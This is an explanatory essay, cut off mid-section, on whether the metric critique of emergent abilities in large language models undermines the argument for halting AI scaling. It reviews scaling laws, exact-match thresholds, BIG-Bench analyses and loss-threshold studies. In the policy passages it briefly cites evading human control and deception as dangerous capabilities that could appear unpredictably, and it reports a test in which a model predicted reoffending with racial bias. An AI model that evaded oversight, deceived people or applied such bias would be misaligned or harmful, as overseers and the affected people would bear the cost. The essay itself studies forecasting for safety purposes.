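# Does the metric critique of emergent AI abilities weaken the case for halting AI scaling?

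## What are emergent abilities, and how did they become a reason to stop scaling?

Since 2022, AI researchers have used "emergent ability" to mean an ability that large language models have, that smaller models of the same kind lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In March 2023, the signatories of an open letter used the term when they called on AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The worry is that if abilities appear without warning, a dangerous one may too. A few weeks later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the reported jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the models. Whether their critique weakens the case for stopping depends on how much that case relies on abilities being unpredictable.

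### Models, loss and scores

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes a large language model as a deep neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a "13B" model has 13 billion of them. Researchers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications.

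At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate its loss, researchers take text the model did not train on, record the probability p it gave to each token that came next, and average −ln p over all of those tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. If the model always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss would be 1.39, and raising that probability to one half would reduce the loss to 0.69.

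Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a power law in model size, in the amount of training data and in computing power, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. A scaling law is a fitted curve of this kind. In its basic form it reads

L(C) = L∞ + a / C^α

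where C stands for size, data or computing power, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, a is a constant from the fit, and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss comes down. If both axes count in powers of ten, the part of the loss above the floor falls along a nearly straight line. A developer can therefore train several small models, extend the line, and read off the loss of a large model before paying for it. The line is shallow: according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. It also has no guarantee behind it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because its slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

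Most people care about a model's performance on downstream tasks such as arithmetic, translation or programming, not its loss. Researchers test these tasks with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers. The metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. A pass-or-fail metric such as exact match gives credit only for a fully correct answer, so a sum that is wrong only in its last digit scores the same as a blank. A continuous metric measures partial progress, for example by recording the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

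### The 2022 definition and its examples

The version of emergence that reached machine learning goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) took from it the idea that quantitative changes in a system can produce qualitative changes in its behaviour. They define emergence more narrowly, calling an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They conclude that such an ability cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating the performance of the smaller models. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call this definition the most used in the academic literature, and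 *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, reports more than 5,500 citations of the 2022 paper.

Most of the examples come from few-shot prompting, in which the input contains a few solved problems and the model must solve a new one without further training. One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then its score rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern, with the rise at about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

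| Task | Model | Parameters | Training operations at which the score left chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13B | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (answering questions truthfully) | Gopher | 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

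The history of the last row explains why the idea caught on. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 failed the test, and its developers suspected that a model that reads in both directions might do better than one that reads only from left to right. Google's PaLM then passed with the same left-to-right design and several times the compute. Experts had seen no improvement as models grew and wrongly concluded that scale would not help.

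All these thresholds belong to models from 2020 to 2022 and are only of historical interest. Even then they were not fixed. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, although LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not. They suspect that better training data and design differences explain this, but nobody had run the expensive experiments needed to check. The ability to follow written instructions after special training first appeared at 68 billion parameters, and another group soon obtained similar behaviour with 11 billion. The scale at which an ability appears therefore depends on the model family and how it is trained, and can fall.

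Wei and colleagues anticipated the later critique. They wrote that exact-match scoring may make a series of small improvements look like a jump, and on six of their tasks the loss on the correct answers had been improving among models that still scored near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete at best, because they also found jumps on classification tasks.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

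*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022), written by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, had made the connection with safety four months before that paper came out. It pointed out that developers can predict a model's overall loss very precisely but cannot predict which specific things the model will be able to do. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 8 percent at 13 billion parameters and 80 percent at 175 billion. A family of Google models that wrote short programs hardly improved over a roughly hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6 percent of the problems at 68 billion parameters to 13 percent at 138 billion.

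This is consistent because loss is an average over an enormous range of text. A single task is a tiny part of that range, so performance on it can change a great deal while the average barely moves. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

They gave several reasons why the combination matters. Companies are drawn to invest in larger models because they can predict roughly what return a model will bring, but they can't predict what abilities it will have when they release it. Harmful abilities may appear only at a scale that no earlier model reached, so experiments on small models would miss them. Even after training, developers may not know most of what a language model can do, because people can type anything into it.

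To illustrate this last point, they asked models of increasing size to predict which defendants would reoffend, a task they consider illegitimate for a language model. They used records of people arrested in one Florida county and compared the models' predictions with those of COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm already accused of racial bias. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model's false positive rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times as high for COMPAS.

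The experiment illustrates an ability that went unnoticed because nobody had thought to test for it, but it is a poor example of a sudden one. Ganguli and colleagues report that the racial disparity grew smoothly from about 12 billion parameters upwards, as did the toxicity of model-generated text in another of their tests. They had only an impression of how common true jumps are, which was that they occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare. They asked for research into whether any leading indicators come before these jumps, and so treated unpredictability as the state of knowledge in 2022. They recommended computing resources for universities, better tools for testing models, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour before release, and experiments with new forms of governance, but did not ask for a halt.

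### Sharp is one thing, unforecastable another

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo noticed that the word "emergent" combines two properties. One is sharpness, which means that an ability goes from absent to present over a narrow range of scale. They call the other unpredictability. Deciding whether to halt scaling requires a strict definition of this second property: an ability is unforecastable if nobody can predict it before the model is trained, using any method available at that time. Two invented curves show that either property can occur without the other.

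| Training operations | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A, score in percent | 2 | 2 | 3 | 85 | 95 |
| Curve B, score in percent | 10 | 20 | 24 | 40 | 60 |

Curve A is sharp and forecastable. Suppose that three earlier model families of different designs all made this jump when their loss fell below 2.0, and that a scaling law fitted to the new family's small models predicts a loss of 2.0 at 5 × 10²³ operations. The developers can then predict that the model at 10²³ will lack the ability and the model at 10²⁴ will have it, even though the scores up to that point show no sign of it. Curve A still fits Wei and colleagues' definition. The conclusion they introduce with "thus" holds only for forecasts that extend the line of past scores, and a developer may have other evidence.

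Curve B is gradual, since no tenfold increase in compute adds more than 20 points, but it can't be forecast from its early scores. Suppose the ability becomes dangerous at a score of 50, and we have only the first three scores. A straight line through them reaches 50 somewhere beyond 10²⁶ operations. If the gains instead keep shrinking as they did at first, from 10 points to 4 and so on, the curve levels off below 27 and never reaches 50. Both forecasts are badly wrong, because the curve actually passes 50 between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations.

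Philosophers and students of complex systems often mean something else by emergence. Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the dispute over metrics misses what he sees as the real issue, that the capacities of a whole network do not reduce to the behaviour of its parts. He may be right about irreducibility, but it has little bearing on whether safeguards can be ready, because an ability could be irreducible in his sense and still appear when predicted.

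### From a research finding to a call for a halt

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023. The institute's website shows 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols under which systems would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". This proposal was for a halt, meaning a commitment not to train models beyond a stated limit for a set time or until a condition is met, rather than a slowdown, which only reduces the pace.

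The letter mentions emergence once. The signatories say they do not want to stop AI development in general, only to step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", and they offer no evidence there for that description. Elsewhere they write that not even the creators of these systems can understand, predict or reliably control them. Unpredictability is one of several concerns they raise, which also include propaganda, lost jobs and the power of unelected technology leaders.

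In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, developed the idea more fully (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). It described the Unexpected Capabilities Problem, in which dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon or evading human control, "can arise unpredictably and undetected". The problem has several sources. Some abilities improve suddenly with scale, there are far too many possible tasks to test, and users find ways to get more out of a model after its release, by training it further on their own data, asking it to reason step by step, or connecting it to tools such as search engines. The metric critique concerns only the sudden improvements. Anderljung and colleagues knew of the critique but were not persuaded, partly because an all-or-nothing result, such as whether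 a car crashes, is often the one that matters.

They said that no rigorous method existed for reliably determining in advance whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities, but they did not conclude that training should stop. They proposed safety standards, reporting duties, risk assessments before release, and possibly licences. They also suggested that developers avoid large leaps in compute from one model to the next and try to predict a model's capabilities from small versions of it before training begins. So a pessimistic view of forecasting is compatible with a much milder policy than the letter's.

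The concern has lasted longer than the models that prompted it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) counts the unpredictable appearance of powerful capabilities among the most significant risks in AI development, because the unpredictability makes it hard to prepare safeguards in advance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) repeats the contrast between predictability and surprise, and gives deception as its example of an ability that would be bad to discover late.

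None of these authors sets out the whole argument for a halt step by step. The version below combines the researchers' warnings with the letter's demand.

1. Dangerous abilities may appear as developers scale models up.
2. Nobody can tell beforehand when a given dangerous ability will appear. *(This premise is the target of the metric critique.)*
3. Safeguards against that ability therefore cannot be ready when it appears.
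4. So developers should halt scaling.

If the scoring rule causes the jumps while the underlying model improves steadily, a better metric might reveal a dangerous ability as it develops, and premise 3 would lose its support. But premise 2 is about forecasting, so to refute it, critics would have to show that developers can predict where a smooth curve like B is going.

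## How can the choice of metric make steady progress look like a sudden jump?

If the chance of getting each token right rises slowly as models grow, models scored by exact match will fail nearly every question across a wide range of sizes, then begin to succeed over a fairly narrow range. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* gives a short derivation of this effect, adds a second explanation involving small test sets, and compares both with published results.

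### From loss to score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo begin with a scaling law. For a family of models with N parameters, they suppose that the average loss per token is

loss(N) = (N / c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that the loss falls as N grows. They chose this form for illustration, and another smooth decline would serve as well. Since the loss on a token is −ln p, the chance of getting one token right is

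p = exp(−loss)

Now take a question whose answer is k tokens long. If the model's errors on the different tokens are independent, its chance of a perfect answer is

exact match ≈ p^k = exp(−k × loss)

and the number of tokens it should be expected to get wrong is

wrong tokens ≈ k(1 − p)

The authors measure the second quantity with token edit distance, which counts how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. For an answer of five tokens, the formulas give these results:

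| Loss per token | Chance of getting one token right | Exact-match score | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.35 | 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 0.2 |

Between the first and second rows, the model makes one fewer mistake per answer, and its exact-match score rises by 14 points. Between the second and third rows, it again makes one fewer mistake, but the score rises by more than 40 points. Mistakes fall at a steady rate, but the exact-match score, which counts only perfect answers, rises little at first and then jumps.

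"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" acknowledges in a footnote that its independence assumption is false, and an appendix calls a constant error rate per token "empirically false". The paper keeps the approximation because its curves resemble the published ones.

The assumption matters most when some questions are much harder than others. Suppose a model always gets half of the questions right and, on the other half, has a 40 percent chance of getting each of five tokens right. Its average chance per token is 70 percent, for which the formula gives a score of 17 percent, but the model scores just over 50 percent. When errors cluster like this, exact match distorts progress less than the formula suggests, so the metric can't fully explain a jump on such a task.

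### What exact match can and cannot explain

In this model, longer answers delay the rise in the score without making it steeper. With a = −α, the exact-match formula is exp(−k(N/c)^(−a)), which equals exp(−(N/C)^(−a)) if C = c × k^(1/a). On a graph with a logarithmic size axis, the curve for k-token answers is the one-token curve shifted right by a factor of k^(1/a). If the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, a model must be about 200 times larger to score as well on five-token answers as on one-token answers. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives the same factor. Researchers who test both kinds of question on the same range of models may see the upper part of the first curve and only the flat lower part of the second.

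Ganguli and colleagues reported that GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition rose from about 1 to 8 to 80 percent as model size increased. If each answer counts as three tokens, the formulas convert these scores to roughly 2.4, 1.7 and 0.2 wrong tokens, a fairly even decline on a logarithmic size axis. So the critique works on the best-known example of a jump, at least as a rough calculation.

The same calculation shows that the metric explains only part of the jump. For the score to go from 8 to 80 percent, the loss per token on these sums must have fallen by a factor of about 11, however many tokens the answers contain, because k cancels out. The number of parameters grew about thirteenfold over that stretch, which at a few percent per doubling would have reduced loss on general text by perhaps a fifth. Although exact match can explain why the smaller models appeared to make no progress,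 it can't explain why GPT-3 improved so much faster at addition than at predicting text in general. Researchers could not have predicted that difference from the scaling law for general text.

### Thresholds in multiple-choice tests

Compounding errors cannot explain jumps on tests where the model only chooses from given options, and Wei and colleagues had doubted the metric explanation for this reason. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the usual metric for such tests, Multiple Choice Grade, has a threshold. It is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose a question has two options, and successively larger models give the correct one a probability of 40, 45, 49 and 51 percent. Their grades are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, a continuous metric, is in this case the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct option. It improves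 gradually, from 0.36 to 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24 (lower is better).

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general pattern, in which a benchmark converts a hidden continuous score into a yes or no. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* proves that the yes-or-no score must jump when the hidden score passes the threshold for a yes, no matter how small the steps in which the hidden score rises. A jump in the yes-or-no score is therefore not evidence that the hidden score jumped.

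A jump in a score based on a pass/fail threshold doesn't show whether the underlying progress was smooth or sudden. A benchmark score is an average over many questions. If models pass the threshold on different questions at different sizes, the average rises gradually even though each question flips from 0 to 1. A sharp rise in the average requires many questions to flip at about the same size, and the threshold doesn't explain why they would.

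### Too few questions and too few models

Small test sets add to the effect. A model that gets each of five tokens right a quarter of the time has an exact-match accuracy of about 0.1 percent. If researchers give it 100 questions, the chance that it answers at least one correctly is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 percent. About nine times out of ten, they will record a score of zero and may conclude that the model lacks the ability. They would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

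Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of resolution, because a test with n questions cannot distinguish scores that differ by less than 1/n. Exact match makes the problem worse, since the scores of weak models shrink geometrically with the length of the answer. Multiple-choice tests can be coarse too. A task on logical arguments that Wei and colleagues examined has only 32 questions, so each answer changes the score by about 3 percentage points.

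A performance curve can also look abrupt when few large models are tested. In March 2023 OpenAI gave outsiders access to four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so nobody outside the company could tell whether performance between those two sizes had risen steadily or jumped.

### The arithmetic experiment

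In the first test, these four models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance jumped when the answer had four or five digits, but scoring the same outputs by token edit distance showed steady improvement with model size. Lengthening the answer from one digit to five reduced exact-match accuracy roughly geometrically and increased the edit distance roughly in proportion, as the derivation implies.

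Next they generated more test questions and kept exact match as the metric. All four models, including those that had looked incapable, now scored above chance on both tasks. This is the most direct evidence for the sample-size explanation. It also matters for safety because a recorded zero may be a very small number that could have been measured with more questions.

Berti and colleagues object that the edit-distance curves are irregular at several answer lengths, and that the paper gives no error bounds or statistical tests to support its claim of a "qualitative" match. Both objections are sound. Four models cannot establish that a curve is smooth, let alone predictable, and the paper does not forecast the largest model's score from the other three.

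The survey also questions whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is wrong by 7,000, but only one digit needs changing. This is a fair complaint about usefulness, but it misses the metric's purpose in the critique, which was to find out whether small models were improving in any respect.

A related but more serious worry is that a model's edit distance could improve while it remained unable to add. For example, it might learn to add the units column, and so get the last digit right, without learning to carry. A steady fall in wrong tokens may come from learning several partial skills, and a model that has learned some of them will not necessarily learn the rest.

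Finally, Berti and colleagues object in their survey to how the paper presents the results with more test data. The paper plots exact-match accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look modest. They suggest that this is a significant jump, and it plainly is. The paper's caption goes too far in saying that the claimed abilities "evaporate" with better statistics. But the steep rise doesn't refute the paper, because its own formula predicts one under exact match. With the extra questions, the small models' scores were low but measurable, and they were rising, so there was evidence of improvement before the jump. In the terms used earlier, the ability stayed sharp and became a better candidate for forecasting.

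### The survey of BIG-Bench

Other model families were closed to outsiders, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results on BIG-Bench for their second test. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), 450 researchers compiled this collection of 204 tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that the jumps should appear under every reasonable metric if abilities really emerge in models, but should cluster under a few harsh metrics if the choice of metric produces them.

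"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found any sign of emergence under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In Jason Wei's hand-annotated list, the jumps appeared under 4 of the 39, and more than 92 percent of them came from just two metrics, Multiple Choice Grade and Exact String Match.

The 92 percent figure is less decisive than it sounds, because if most tasks used the same two metrics, most of the jumps would appear under those metrics whatever their cause. The paper partly answers this objection by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores the same task under several metrics, so the absence of jumps under the other metrics is informative.

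They also suspect that some jumps are flukes. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are so many combinations that a few might look emergent by chance. (These counts multiply to roughly 90,000, although the paper puts the total at about a million.)

To arrive at the figure of 5 metrics, the authors used an "emergence score" from the BIG-Bench project:

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared changes from one model size to the next)

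with a minus sign if performance fell as models grew. Berti and colleagues report that the authors counted a case as emergent only if this score exceeded 100, and they consider that far too strict. They give the example of four models that achieve 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The range is 85 points and the changes are 5, 10 and 70, so the median squared change is 100, its root is 10, and the emergence score is only 8.5.

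The example shows that the formula can miss what most people would call a jump, but this barely weakens the critique. Performance doubles twice before the leap, so the smaller models were visibly improving, whereas Wei and colleagues' definition requires them to stay near chance. If the results had been 5, 5.1, 5.2 and 90 percent, the emergence score would have been 850. The formula gives a higher score when performance is flat before the jump, which fits the definition, but the score is also very sensitive to noise in the small models' results.

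The published account of the meta-analysis gives no cut-off of 100 and describes a high score as only suggestive of emergence. The meta-analysis therefore also used Wei's annotations. The 92 percent figure comes from those annotations, so it would stand even without the emergence score.

### Changing the metric for LaMDA

The BIG-Bench data included the outputs of Google's LaMDA models, so the authors could rescore individual tasks. They chose tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped under Multiple Choice Grade, and the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score.

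Berti and colleagues note that there were only three such tasks. On one of them, about Swahili and English proverbs, they see no jump under the original metric either, which leaves two.

The Brier score, where lower is better, can also improve a good deal without any gain in ability. A model that picks an option at random on each question of a two-option test, and assigns that option a probability of 90 percent, gets an average score of 0.41. A model that always assigns 50 percent to each option gets 0.25.

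A model that is merely becoming less overconfident would produce a smooth Brier curve without getting closer to picking the right answer. This may matter for LaMDA in particular. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that its larger versions gave less extreme probabilities. The losses on the correct and incorrect options fell together as the models grew, and separated only at the scale where accuracy began to climb. To see whether progress towards the ability is steady, researchers would need to track the gap between the two losses.

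### Do jumps remain under partial credit?

The survey's main counterexamples are four tasks on which performance reportedly still jumps under metrics that give partial credit: modified arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, French–English translation, and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. The evidence comes largely from Wei and colleagues, who rescored three tasks that require written answers and found that the jumps remained under every metric BIG-Bench offered for those tasks, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT.

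Even a metric that gives partial credit can change abruptly. BLEU scores an answer by the share of its short word sequences, usually up to four words long, that also appear in a reference text. It takes the geometric mean of the shares for each length, so a zero at any length makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of the answer "hello there general", which scores 0 against an identical reference because it contains no sequence of four words. In their simulations, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for instance from 5 to 10 percent.

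The critique therefore predicts jumps under these two metrics, and the survey is wrong to call them jumps under continuous metrics. The French–English example, which Berti and colleagues trace to a BLEU score, is much weaker evidence against the critique as a result. The simulations do not cover BLEURT, so the objection still applies to that metric, though it is weaker.

Wei and colleagues' appendix already contained stronger evidence against the critique. For modified arithmetic, phonetic transliteration and unscrambling words, they plotted LaMDA's loss on the correct answers, which is a continuous metric. The early improvement in loss fits the critique, but the curve also had an "elbow" where the scores took off and loss began improving faster, so the metric exaggerated a change that was partly there already. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly concludes that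 the choice of metric explains some reported cases in the wider literature, while others show sharp transitions on continuous metrics too.

### Manufactured jumps in vision models

For their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, small networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it, on a standard set of photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then invented a metric that counts only the images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off. With certain cut-offs, the same networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images.

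Changing the metric had much the same effect on results for networks that recognise handwriting. Accuracy rose gradually with network size when each correct character earned credit. But when a network had to get several characters right together to earn any, the ability seemed to appear suddenly, and this effect was stronger for longer sets of characters.

These experiments prove that the choice of metric alone can produce a convincing jump in several network designs, even when the network itself does not change abruptly. They cannot show that the jumps in language models arose in the same way, and Berti and colleagues accept them with that limit. In practice, the experiments are a warning against treating a sudden rise in pass-or-fail scores as evidence of an abrupt change in the model, because the graph looks the same whether or not one occurred.

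### What the authors claim

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* made a stronger claim as a preprint than in the version that appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2023. The preprint described metric choice as "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but the published version described it as "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions include a warning that nothing in the paper should be taken to mean that large language models cannot display emergent abilities.

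In the published paper, Schaeffer and colleagues also discuss a rival explanation by Ethan Caballero and colleagues, in which the scaling law itself has breaks where the slope changes. They say both explanations could be true, with some abilities appearing abruptly and others only seeming to. They add that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they knew of no research on whether human judgements have thresholds. This caveat matters for dangerous abilities, where a pass-or-fail metric may be the most relevant.

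Schaeffer drew a much larger conclusion in public. *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, quoted the pause letter's phrase about unpredictable models with emergent capabilities and reported his view that this particular concern could perhaps be dropped. He said of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

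The experiments do not show that a model's abilities can be predicted before it is trained. Schaeffer and his colleagues redrew the curves of existing models, on tasks whose correct answers they knew, after other researchers had found the jumps. They did not predict any ability in advance, a problem Schaeffer took up the following year. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the paper gives no way to tell beforehand which metrics will show a jump or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

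## Which sudden changes remain when the metric is continuous?

Researchers have found sudden changes that remain under continuous metrics, mostly in small networks or between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during a single training run. The best-documented case in larger language models extends to 32 billion parameters and somewhat more training compute than GPT-3 used, so it provides little direct evidence about today's largest models.

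### What could cause a jump

*From Approximation to Emergence* separates three causes of an apparent jump, each of which needs different evidence: a threshold in the metric, a sharp transition of the kind physicists study in finite systems, and the formation of a new mechanism inside the network.

If the metric causes the jump, a continuous score calculated from the same outputs should rise steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues relied on this test, but averaging over different questions can produce a jump even in a continuous score. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are hard. Four successively larger models score 60, 50, 40 and 60 percent on the easy half, and 0, 10, 20 and 40 percent on the hard half. Their overall scores are 30, 30, 30 and 50 percent. The average stays flat for the first three models because gains on the hard questions offset losses on the easy ones.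 The book therefore advises researchers to score easy and hard questions separately, vary the prompts, and remove the solved examples, since a model may owe its success to those examples.

The second cause is easiest to see outside machine learning. If someone adds links at random between a hundred points, the largest connected group grows fairly gradually. Among a million points, a group containing a sizeable share of them appears soon after the average point has one link. The larger the system, the narrower the range over which it switches. One theory in the book treats an ability in this way, as something that appears once enough of the regularities a model has learned link up. Near the critical point, such a system roughly follows

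score = F((λ − λc) × s^(1/ν))

where λ is the condition that changes (the variety of tasks in the training data, for example), λc is its critical value, s is the size of the system, ν is a constant, and F is the same curve for every size. If ν is 2, a system 100 times as large switches over a range one tenth as wide. To identify a transition of this kind, researchers would measure the score at several sizes and check that a single choice of λc and ν makes all the curves coincide.

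Theorists have derived a related transition for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It memorises its training tasks unless they are varied enough, in which case it learns to solve new tasks from examples. The book lists proving such scaling for more realistic transformers as an open problem, so this explanation is still mostly a hypothesis for actual language models.

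A new mechanism means that the network has begun to solve the task by a different internal procedure, which no score can establish. Researchers have to find a circuit, a group of components that work together, whose development predicts the ability, then show that the ability disappears when they disable the circuit and returns when they restore its activity. The book's criteria also include a mathematical model that predicts the threshold. The causes can combine, so a circuit may grow slowly while a pass-or-fail metric exaggerates its effect.

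### A shared threshold in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, studied the loss at which abilities appear, rather than the model size. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less, so they expected loss to be a better guide than model size to how much a model has learned. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using 3 trillion tokens for the two smaller models and 2.5 trillion for the largest. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens.

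On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance level until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (mathematical word problems). Models of different sizes scored about the same at the same loss. When the researchers plotted scores against training compute instead, the three models' curves no longer coincided on most tasks.

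To test whether the metric caused the sudden change, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval in two other ways. The first was the probability that the model gave to the correct choice. Each question has four options, and the correct one is equally often A, B, C or D, so a model whose probabilities don't depend on the question averages exactly 25 percent, however confident it is. The average probability stayed flat while the loss was above the threshold and rose once the loss fell below it, just as accuracy did.

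The other metric was the Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors of all four probabilities. This score was already improving before the loss reached 2.2, which seems to support the 2023 critique. Du and colleagues reply that a model can improve its Brier score by becoming less overconfident. If it always gives every option 25 percent, it scores 0.75 without using the question. They count 0.75 as chance level, and their models did better than that only after passing the threshold.

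Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA curves in the critique. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the tasks whose jumps had supposedly vanished. This conclusion depends on that guess, but it agrees with Wei and colleagues' earlier observation that LaMDA's probabilities became less extreme before its answers became more accurate.

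The continuous metrics left a bend in the curve, because below a loss of 2.2 the scores climbed gradually. Du and colleagues redefine emergence to match. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it:

performance above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f increases as L falls. For a fixed amount of training data, a scaling law turns this into a threshold in model size:

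N > N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

where N is the number of parameters, N₀ is a constant from the fit, and L∞ and α are the scaling law's floor and exponent.

Under the second formula, an ability could first appear at a definite model size and then improve slowly rather than sharply. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 2.2, the floor is 1.7 and α is 0.1. The ability first appears when N is about 1,000 times N₀, and reducing the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 would then take a model about 165 times larger. Even with such a slow rise, nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the flat part of the curve.

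The evidence for the threshold is limited. Du and colleagues used continuous metrics only for MMLU and C-Eval. They scored the maths problems by exact match, so the critique may still explain that part of the result. They also saw the threshold only within three long training runs. The 28 smaller models they trained, on up to 500 billion tokens each, all stayed close to chance on the four benchmarks. Using two public model families, LLaMA and Pythia, they confirmed that loss predicts scores on easier tasks. They could not check the threshold with these models, because the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K and LLaMA's developers had not released checkpoints. Loss also depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens, so the threshold value of 2.2 has no meaning for other model families.

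### The same network, trained hundreds of times

Scaling curves usually contain one training run for each model size. But each run involves chance, because the network's initial parameters and the order of its training data are random. A number called the seed determines both. To see how much chance matters, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds. In their main experiment, the networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained 200 copies at each size, changing the size by varying either the number of layers or their width.

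At many sizes the copies fell into two groups. One group could add the longer numbers and the other mostly failed, with few copies in between. Exact match might have created this division, so the researchers also used a continuous error score. For each sum, they recorded the loss on every token of the answer and kept the highest:

error = average, over all sums, of the highest loss on any one token

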